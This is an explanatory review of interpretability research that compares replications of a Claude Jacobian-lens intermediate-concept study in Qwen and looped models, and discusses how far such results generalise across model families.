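Two groups have each repeated a large part of the Claude study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda's team worked from an advance draft of the study. They fitted their J-lens on 25 prompts instead of 1,000 and wrote new questions suited to Qwen's abilities. They measured how highly the intermediate concept ranked in readouts and how much swaps changed the probability of the new answer.

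| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated for both readouts and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Reporting a swapped concept | Weak but positive effect |
| Thinking about a topic while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
| Two-hop questions | Weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
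| Rhyming poetry | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda counts the word associations as a success, because the test accepted only one word for each prompt even where several would have fitted. He thinks the poor results on poetry and arithmetic could be due to a mistake by his team or to Qwen's weaker abilities. The small number of prompts used to fit the lens is a less likely cause, since a lens fitted on ten prompts worked almost as well in Claude.

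The two-hop result matters most for intermediate concepts. Swapping the intermediate concept seemed to work weakly at first, but when the team compared it with swapping the answer directly, the answer swap always worked better. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better. If Nanda is right that his questions were too easy and let Qwen reach the answer by parallel association, harder questions might give a result more like Claude's.

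For *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid of Fin AI Research ran eleven groups of experiments on Qwen and two smaller looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. The researchers fitted every lens on the same 1,000 prompts. This table shows their main swap results beside those from Claude:

| Model | Two-hop questions answered correctly without a swap | Successful two-hop swaps | Successes when one swap had to work across many questions |
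|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57 of 90 (63%) | 47 of 90 (52%) | 80 of 192 (42%) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 43 of 90 (48%) | 26 of 90 (29%) | 73 of 192 (38%) |
| Huginn-0125 | 25 of 90 (28%) | 5 of 90 (6%) | 25 of 192 (13%) |
| Claude | Nearly all of 50 (Sonnet 4.5) | 54–70% of 50 (three models) | 76 of 192 (40%) |

The paper's "base" figures measure how well each model does the task without any swap, not with a control swap. They matter because a swap is less likely to succeed when the model can't answer the original question. If all the successful swaps were on questions the model could normally answer, the success rates on those questions would be 82% for Qwen, 60% for Ouro and 20% for Huginn. These are upper limits, since some successes may have come from other questions. The gap between Qwen and Claude could therefore be partly or wholly due to Qwen knowing fewer of the answers.

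On the test that applied one swap to many questions, Qwen's success rate was very close to Claude's. Ouro's was only slightly lower, although Ouro has about a tenth of Qwen's parameters. In Ouro and Huginn, as in Claude, swaps between countries worked best (33 successes out of 48 in Ouro and 12 in Huginn), and swaps between number words failed in every trial. The paper doesn't break down Qwen's results by category.

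Wang and Reid also removed one concept at a time from questions that named the concept. Qwen kept its correct answer in 72% of cases, Ouro in 71% and Huginn in 61%. Removing the direction of an unrelated word never changed an answer in any of the models, so the effect was specific to the concept.

One Claude result did not carry over to Qwen. Gurnee and colleagues injected a concept unrelated to the prompt and asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. According to *J-Space*, Claude named the concept in a majority of trials across 100 concepts. In Qwen, no injected concept ranked higher than 173rd among the possible answers. Ouro named 31% of the concepts, and Huginn named none. Yet when Wang and Reid swapped a concept the model was already about to name, the new one reached the top five in 69% of trials in Qwen, 80% in Ouro and 98% in Huginn. Qwen's rate is lower than Claude's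 88%, but the effect looks stronger than the weak one Nanda's team found in the same model. The two teams used different lenses, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

### Why the two Qwen results are compatible

Wang and Reid changed about half of Qwen's two-hop answers by swapping the intermediate concept, while Nanda's team found that swapping the answer was more effective. Both findings can be true, because swapping the intermediate concept could change half the answers and still be less effective than swapping the answer.

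Replacing France with China can make Qwen answer "Beijing" whether it derives the capital from the country or reaches it by parallel association. A changed answer alone therefore doesn't show that the model took one step after the other. Researchers have to try swapping the answer at the same layers to distinguish the two explanations.

Nanda's team made that comparison, and the results on their questions did not support a step from the country to the capital. Wang and Reid report no answer swaps, so their 52% shows that the intermediate concept can control Qwen's answers, but not how it does so. Their removal experiment weakly points the same way as Nanda's result. Removing the answer's direction left 53% of Qwen's answers intact, compared with 72% after removing the concept, so the answer's direction mattered more. But those questions named the concept, and a model that works in steps could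 give the same result if the removal covered layers where it had already computed the answer.

The teams also used different questions. Qwen may derive some answers in steps and reach others by association, so each team's result may depend partly on its mix of questions.

### Models that reuse their layers

A model's design can determine whether a swap works, as results from Ouro and Huginn show. Ouro loops each prompt through all 48 of its layers four times. When Wang and Reid made the same swap throughout loops 2 to 4, it succeeded in 38% of the 192 trials, compared with 21% in loop 2 alone, 29% in loop 3 alone and 25% in loop 4 alone.

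The researchers tracked the rankings of both answers through the loops to find out why. After a failed swap in loop 2, the new answer typically reached seventh place by the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, it had fallen to 44th and the original answer had returned to first. The later loops had apparently recomputed the original concept from the unaltered prompt. Swaps in loop 4 failed because the original answer was already in first place when the loop began, and the swap wasn't strong enough to displace it.

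Removing a concept gave a similar result. When the researchers removed one concept direction in loop 2, all 42 of Ouro's correct answers stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best described the activation, only six did. Ouro could evidently rebuild one missing concept but not most of what its J-space contained. Someone who removed only the one direction might have concluded that Ouro didn't use the concept at all.

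Huginn repeats a block of four layers, which it ran 16 times in these experiments. A swap near the end worked as well as one that also covered earlier repetitions, but a swap in only the earlier repetitions succeeded in 3% of trials. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition, which seems to keep its concepts in place. When the researchers replaced that input partway through with the encoding of another prompt, the model gave the other prompt's answer in all 30 cases.

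The question about the boot-shaped country shows how the two models differ in ability. Ouro correctly answered that Italy had used the lira. Over its loops, "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 combinations of layer and position in its J-space, while "euro" fell from 259 in loop 2 to 188. Huginn wrongly answered that the currency was the euro, and words for Italy or its currency appeared at only five combinations in the whole network. With the intermediate concept almost entirely missing, there would have been nothing to swap. The missing concept may also explain some of Huginn's failures on two-hop questions.

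Further training changed these results little. The researchers repeated the experiments on a version of Ouro that its developers had trained on about 8.3 million additional examples, including maths, code and science. The two-hop success rate fell from 29% to 24%, and the rate for one swap across many questions fell from 38% to 35%. The model's normal score on the two-hop questions also fell, from 43 to 35 out of 90.

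### Settings that suit one model and not another

Neuronpedia now offers J-lenses for models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open-weight) families. The largest is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Anyone can use these lenses to try a swap in a browser, but Neuronpedia's team found that it was easy to intervene too strongly on smaller models, and they got the intended answer only by applying the swap to fewer layers.

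The experiments on strength support this warning. Doubling the strength of swaps helped in Claude, but it cut the success rate across many questions from 38% to 7% in Ouro and from 13% to 1% in Huginn. Ouro and Huginn are both small and looped, so we can't tell from these figures which property makes them sensitive to strength. A researcher who used Claude's stronger setting in Ouro would have concluded that swaps hardly work there. Ouro also needed the swap in every remaining loop, so using fewer layers isn't always the remedy.

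The J-lens performs poorly by one measure in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, two old OpenAI models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. In an independent comparison, the logit lens was better at identifying the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 didn't help. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved its ranking of the right token in early layers about twentyfold, but the logit lens was still better at every layer.

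We can learn little about intermediate concepts from these results, because the comparison included no hidden intermediates and no swaps. In Claude, the J-lens also predicted the next token poorly, yet it found intermediates better than the other lenses did. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

The J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five places further on. This is harder to explain, because its matrix averages effects on later positions, which should have given it an advantage there. This is some evidence that the lens works less well on very small models, or on GPT-2 in particular. To find out whether it also misses their intermediate concepts, someone would have to test it on two-hop questions that these models can answer.

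## What can be inferred from a result in one model family?

The experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support several claims, so whether Claude's spider result would also hold in Gemini or Llama depends on which claim we mean.

| Claim about Claude | How another family could differ |
|---|---|
| The model represents "spider" and uses it to answer | It could go straight from "webs" to "8" |
| It encodes the concept close to the direction for the word "spider" | It could use a direction unrelated to any single word |
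| Such concepts are readable between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth | They could appear earlier, later or in several separate bands |
| Swaps succeed on 70% of two-hop questions | The rate could be anything |
| The J-lens finds the concept | The concept could be there and the lens could miss it |

The first claim is the most likely to hold in other model families because it is the least specific. The success rate is the least likely to hold because it depends on the combination of model, questions, concept directions and layers. If the J-lens fails in another model, researchers who rely on it learn little about the other four claims.

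A claim supported by tests on one model may or may not hold for new prompts in the same model, other sizes, later versions, other families or other architectures. Even rewording an instruction can change a result a lot. When Gurnee and colleagues had Opus 4.5 silently count the characters in a line, the numbers at the top of the J-lens readout matched the true length in 14% of cases with one phrasing of the instruction and 56% with another.

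The researchers don't know how the J-space changes with model size. Claude Opus 4 answered more of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly than the newer Opus 4.5, so later versions aren't always better. A change of architecture can also alter the experiment itself. After researchers swapped a concept in the looped model Ouro, the model recomputed the original.

### Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are not three independent samples

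The swaps worked in three Claude models, but these results may not be three independent confirmations. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes a model as the product of its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and models in one family share much of this. If Anthropic's training data happened to contain many texts that spell out intermediate steps, all three models might learn to represent those steps, and the three results would have the same cause.

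Trott measured how similar related models can be, using Pythia, a family of models of several sizes trained on the same data, with nine random starting points per size. Some attention heads learn to attend to the previous token, and Trott tracked how strongly they did so during training. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Because all the models learned from the same data, even the 0.95 correlation is weak evidence about a model from another developer.

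A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much evidence is lost. If the results from m models have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. Here ρ measures how far siblings depart together from the average across all families. Three models with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.07 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.5. Nobody can estimate ρ from Claude alone, because that takes several families with several models each.

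The same team tested all three Claude models with the same 50 prompts and the same kind of lens, so a flaw in the prompts or the lens would affect all three results.

Results from sibling models still make it unlikely that the finding is an accident of one training run or one model size. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-space existed and affected the output in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. Anthropic's assistant training therefore can't be the only cause, though its choice of pretraining data could be.

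### Thirty-five successes in fifty trials

A success rate of 70% on 50 prompts means 35 successes. The Wilson interval, a common way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.7 and n = 50, this gives (0.738 ± 0.133) / 1.077, or about 56% to 81%. If researchers wrote many sets of 50 similar prompts and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain Sonnet's true success rate on prompts of that kind.

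The interval is calculated as if the prompts were a random sample from a larger collection, so it covers only questions like them. All the prompts had two hops and known intermediates with single-token names, and Sonnet could answer nearly all of them without a swap.

It doesn't cover other families either, and collecting more prompts wouldn't help. With 350 successes in 500 trials, the interval would shrink to about 66% to 74%, but it would still describe only Sonnet. To see the effect, suppose that the true success rate varies between families with a standard deviation of τ, and that a researcher wants to estimate the average over all families. With F families and n prompts in each, the standard error is roughly

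√(τ²/F + p(1 − p)/(Fn))

For τ = 15 percentage points, which is an invented figure, and p = 0.7, the results are:

| Families tested | Prompts per family | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 8.2 |

Testing a hundred times as many prompts in one family barely reduces the error, while spreading 200 prompts over four families halves it. The problem is worse in practice than the table suggests, because researchers can't estimate τ from a single family. A researcher who has tested only Claude doesn't know whether the right figure is 2 points or 30.

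One sound result from one model is enough to show that at least some language models use unspoken intermediate concepts. Results from many families are needed to support a claim about what models usually do.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some things even without Claude's parameters. As long as Anthropic offers the model, anyone can ask it the spider question and see whether it answers "8" without written reasoning. They can also check whether the published figures are consistent with one another. They cannot confirm that "spider" was in the readout, that the swap produced "6", or whether the researchers tried other prompts that failed.

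Anthropic released *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with the raw prompts from its main experiments and its comparison of lenses, as well as code for fitting and using the J-lens. Outsiders can read the prompts to judge whether the questions were easy or relied on close associations such as France and Paris. They can also check the code for mistakes in the method and apply the same procedure to open models. Wang and Reid used the fitting code unmodified for *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, so differences between their results and Anthropic's are less likely to come from how they fitted the lens.

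However, an error in how Anthropic connected the code to its own models would not appear in results from open ones.

If Anthropic gave outsiders access to Claude's activations, they could probably run a basic check of the readouts with modest compute. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports that his team fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, using only four prompts. They did little to check this lens, but its evaluation scores seemed reasonable.

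### Reasons to expect the same elsewhere

Most large language models are transformers that learn to predict text from overlapping sources. If a model in any family answers a two-hop question in two steps, it has to pass the intermediate result between layers. But this doesn't show that a given model takes two steps, or that it stores the result in a form that the J-lens can read.

Two studies also measured how similar separately trained networks are. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), led by Wes Gurnee, who also worked on the J-lens, compared five GPT-2 models that started from different random parameters. Over 100 million tokens of text, only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart in another model that consistently activated on the same inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training in five models. Over 80% kept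 their counterparts from one stage to the next, and removing these neurons made the models' predictions markedly worse.

Because concepts usually spread over many neurons, two models could still both represent "spider" without having any single neuron in common.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions of models trained from different starting points. Their predictions first became more alike during training, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. This is a reason to expect more agreement among large models than among small ones. Agreement was also stronger for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words, and intermediate concepts such as "spider" are mostly content words.

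The boldest case for generalisation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. If this is right, we should be able to infer a good deal about other capable models from results in one.

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Width raises the scores because more similarity appears by chance when each activation contains more numbers relative to the number of examples. Depth also raises them, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best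 match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, so at least one is likely to score high by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that they no longer corresponded, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. In comparisons between vision and language models, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure vanished, but agreement about neighbours remained. If "spider" is closer to "ant" than to "bridge" in one network, it tends to be so in the other, although the actual distances did not agree. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis requires a much stronger kind of agreement than the agreement about neighbours offered as evidence for it.

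### The test in J-space

The most relevant evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026), in which Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow asked whether representations in different models have similar effects, as well as being similar themselves. They fitted J-lenses to 23 base language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma) and compared the directions for 1,456 words.

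Directions from two models can't be compared entry by entry, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. Murphy and Brostow therefore calculated how similar each pair of words was within each model, then compared the two sets of similarities. They used a version of centred kernel alignment (CKA) that removes the bias from small samples. CKA is 1 when the sets match up to scale and about 0 when they are unrelated.

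The average agreement score between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end of the network. When the researchers shuffled the words, it fell to 0.002. Part of the 0.78 comes from the output step, since the unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64. When the researchers kept each model's trained unembedding but replaced the layers with random ones, the score was 0.57, so the layers' training also added to the agreement. Scores rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. The Gemma models scored lower than the rest, at 0.66–0.71.

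They then tested whether a direction from one family would work in another. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they used 6,000 words to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' directions. They applied this rotation to the directions for 300 other words, added each rotated direction to the receiving model's activations, and recorded how the probabilities of about 2,500 further words changed. For example, adding the direction for "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". At mid-depth, the pattern of changes had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the pattern produced by the receiving model's own direction. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, so the rotation achieved 92% of that correlation.

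This makes it plausible that "spider" and "ant" have a similar relationship in many families, and that swapping one for the other would have similar side effects. It doesn't show that those families use "spider" to find the number of legs. Murphy and Brostow measured changes in the words a model produced. Their tests involved no hidden intermediate and no second fact to look up. They did not test Claude, and their main tests covered only base models and single-token words.

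### Similar representations that do not work alike

Inferences from one family also need caution because tokenisers differ. An intermediate concept that has a single token in one family may lack one in another, which makes it invisible to the basic J-lens there. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, only 13,369 met Murphy and Brostow's conditions for comparison, which included being a single token in all five families. They therefore measured agreement only on words that suit the method. Training data matters too, since Qwen's J-space mixes Chinese and English words for the same intermediate.

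A deeper problem is that two models can have very similar representations without being able to use each other's. Zhang and Xin (2026) tested this in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. The conditions were favourable because the two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, share an architecture and a tokeniser. They trained a linear map to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's. After being rescaled to a common length, the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

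The researchers then gave both models the same multi-hop questions and background text, and inserted the translated activations at one layer of the larger model. They counted how many of its 396 answers contained the right word or phrase.

| What the larger model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8.8% |
| Text from the smaller model in place of the background text | 8.3% |
| A small amount of translated activation, added to its own | 9.3% |
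| Translated activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated activations from a different question | 0.6% |
| Its own activations, taken out and put back | 8.8% |

The slight gain from adding a small amount could be due to chance. Replacement left the model unable to answer, and the last row shows that the procedure itself was not the cause. Translated activations from the right question worked hardly better than those from a wrong one, so a similarity of 0.97 was not enough for the larger model to use them.

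Replacement clearly did harm, but the absence of a benefit is weak evidence about whether the smaller model had anything useful to transfer. The larger model rarely answered correctly even without interference, and the results don't show that the smaller one had computed the intermediate concepts. Zhang and Xin also limit their conclusion to this pair of models, this layer and this kind of map.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between models from different developers. A small network learned to translate activations between Qwen2, Microsoft's Phi-3 and a model from Mistral. Cárdenas Piepereit could use a translated activation to pick the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by guessing. But when the translations were inserted while the receiving model was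 writing, only the transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 had a detectable effect. In that transfer, the output resembled the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none for a control question. Neither transfer into the Mistral model had any successes, although their translations had looked just as good.

The same study shows that a high similarity score can mislead. Before the first token was excluded from the calculation, almost any two words had a similarity near 1, because that token's activation is very large whatever the text. The choice of score also matters. By ordinary CKA, the similarity between the middle layers of Qwen2 and Google's FLAN-T5 was about 0.8 before training and 0.01 after it, as if training had made them less alike. A score based on shared neighbours gave the more sensible result, rising from about 0.05 before training to 0.18–0.30 after it.

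These failures are compatible with Murphy and Brostow's success. Murphy and Brostow added one direction to the receiving model's activation and left the rest in place, whereas Zhang and Xin's replacement had to supply everything the later layers needed. A concept swap is more like Murphy and Brostow's procedure.

Models can also work in the same way without having interchangeable activations. If a representation of "spider" translated from one model fails in another, the second model may still have its own representation of "spider" and use it to find the number of legs. But the failures do show that similar representations alone are not enough to infer that two models compute the answer in the same way.

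### Five ways for two models to match

Whether another model has "the same" mechanism as Claude depends on what "the same" means, since mechanisms can be alike in one respect and differ in another. Trott proposes five respects in which two mechanisms might correspond. The framework is mainly about parts of a network, such as attention heads, but we can apply it to the spider result.

| Kind of correspondence | Question for another model | Evidence so far |
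|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does it use "spider" to get "8"? | Swaps of other intermediates have changed answers in several families |
| Positional | Does "spider" appear at a similar depth? | Roughly: in Gemma 3 4B, it ranks first at 65–71% of the depth, inside Claude's range |
| Relational | Does "spider" take effect before "8"? | Mixed: concept swaps took effect first in Claude, but answer swaps worked better in one Qwen test |
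| Configurational | Is "spider" related to "ant" and other words in the same way? | Approximately, for common single-token words in five open families |
| Developmental | Does the route from "spider" to "8" appear at the same point in training? | Unknown |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and the other four as further ways in which they can agree. This fits the spider result. Another model could represent "spider" in different layers and still reason as Claude does. But if swapping the concept never affected the model's answers, a match in layers would be little evidence that the two share a mechanism.

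The framework also gives reason not to expect too much agreement about layers. In Trott's Pythia experiment, the heads that attend to the previous token appeared at almost the same time in every model, after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions varied, even between models that differed only in their random starting points. Trott identified the heads by what they attended to and did not test their effect on the output, so the experiment concerns timing and position, not function. Still, if the same component can appear in different layers of such similar models, Claude's range of 38–92% is a poor guide to where to swap concepts in Llama. Nanda's team found that Qwen's middle layers seemed to form two or three overlapping bands, whereas the Claude study had found one fairly clean block.

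Two of the claims about Claude don't fit neatly among the five. In Trott's scheme, a component either has a function or lacks it, but a swap works on some questions and not on others. If one model used intermediate concepts on 70% of questions and another on 10%, it would be misleading to say simply that they match. The scheme also doesn't cover the measuring tool. If the J-lens works better on one model than on another, that can look like a difference between the models in any of the first four rows.

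Trott adds that the models available for study are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers build them for commercial or research purposes. Even a result found in all of Claude, Qwen, Llama and Gemma would come from similar families, which share a basic architecture and probably much of their training text.

### How to read a failed replication

If researchers repeat the arithmetic experiment on another model and swapping the intermediate value has no effect, the general claim may be false. But three other explanations are common enough to check first.

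| Explanation | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model is too weak | It often gets the original questions wrong, or doesn't know the facts about the replacement concept |
| The prompts are too easy | Swapping the answer works at least as well at the same layers, and harder questions give a different result |
| The tool is badly fitted | The lens also misses intermediates that another method finds in the same model |
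| The claim doesn't hold for this model | The failure persists after the other three have been excluded |

Nanda suggests three possible reasons why some experiments did not replicate in Qwen 3.6 27B: the model is weaker, the prompts were easy, or his own team made mistakes. These explanations are reasonable, but until someone tests them, the failures count somewhat against the general claim.

How much a failed replication counts against a claim depends on how likely the experiment was to succeed if the claim were true, so one careful replication provides as much evidence as several hasty ones. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the experiment would succeed 5% of the time if it were false. If the experiment would succeed 90% of the time when the claim is true, a failure lowers the claim's probability to about 10%. If the model is weak and the lens may be unreliable, so that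 the experiment would succeed only 40% of the time even when the claim is true, a failure lowers the probability to about 39%.

Wang and Reid's choice of tool nearly led them to conclude wrongly that the first three of Ouro's four loops held no readable concepts. They first fitted a J-lens in the usual way, aimed at the network's final output, and its readout for those loops contained only punctuation. When they aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop, meaningful words appeared from the second loop onwards. The first lens had missed these concepts because the effects it measured did not carry across the boundaries between loops.

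The number of prompts used to fit the lens is less often the cause. Huang and Wang fitted lenses to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text, using 1 to 1,000 prompts. The broad difference between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and 100 gave nearly the same pattern as 1,000. But they compared only the overall arrangement of the directions, which a lens can get right even if its direction for a particular word is poor.

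If researchers accept every success and attribute every failure to weak models, easy prompts or bad lenses, no result can count against the claim. Researchers can guard against this by deciding beforehand what the model must be able to do, how the lens must perform and what will count as success. Cárdenas Piepereit did this for the transfer experiments, and reported both the two pairs that failed and the one that passed.

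A failure to replicate the Claude result in Qwen is evidence only against the claim about models in general, because Claude may differ. A success in Qwen makes the Claude result more believable but doesn't confirm it. If both teams used the J-lens, it could have caused the same error in both studies. Agreement between different methods, such as the J-lens and averaged activations in the arithmetic experiment, is therefore stronger evidence than another success with the same method.
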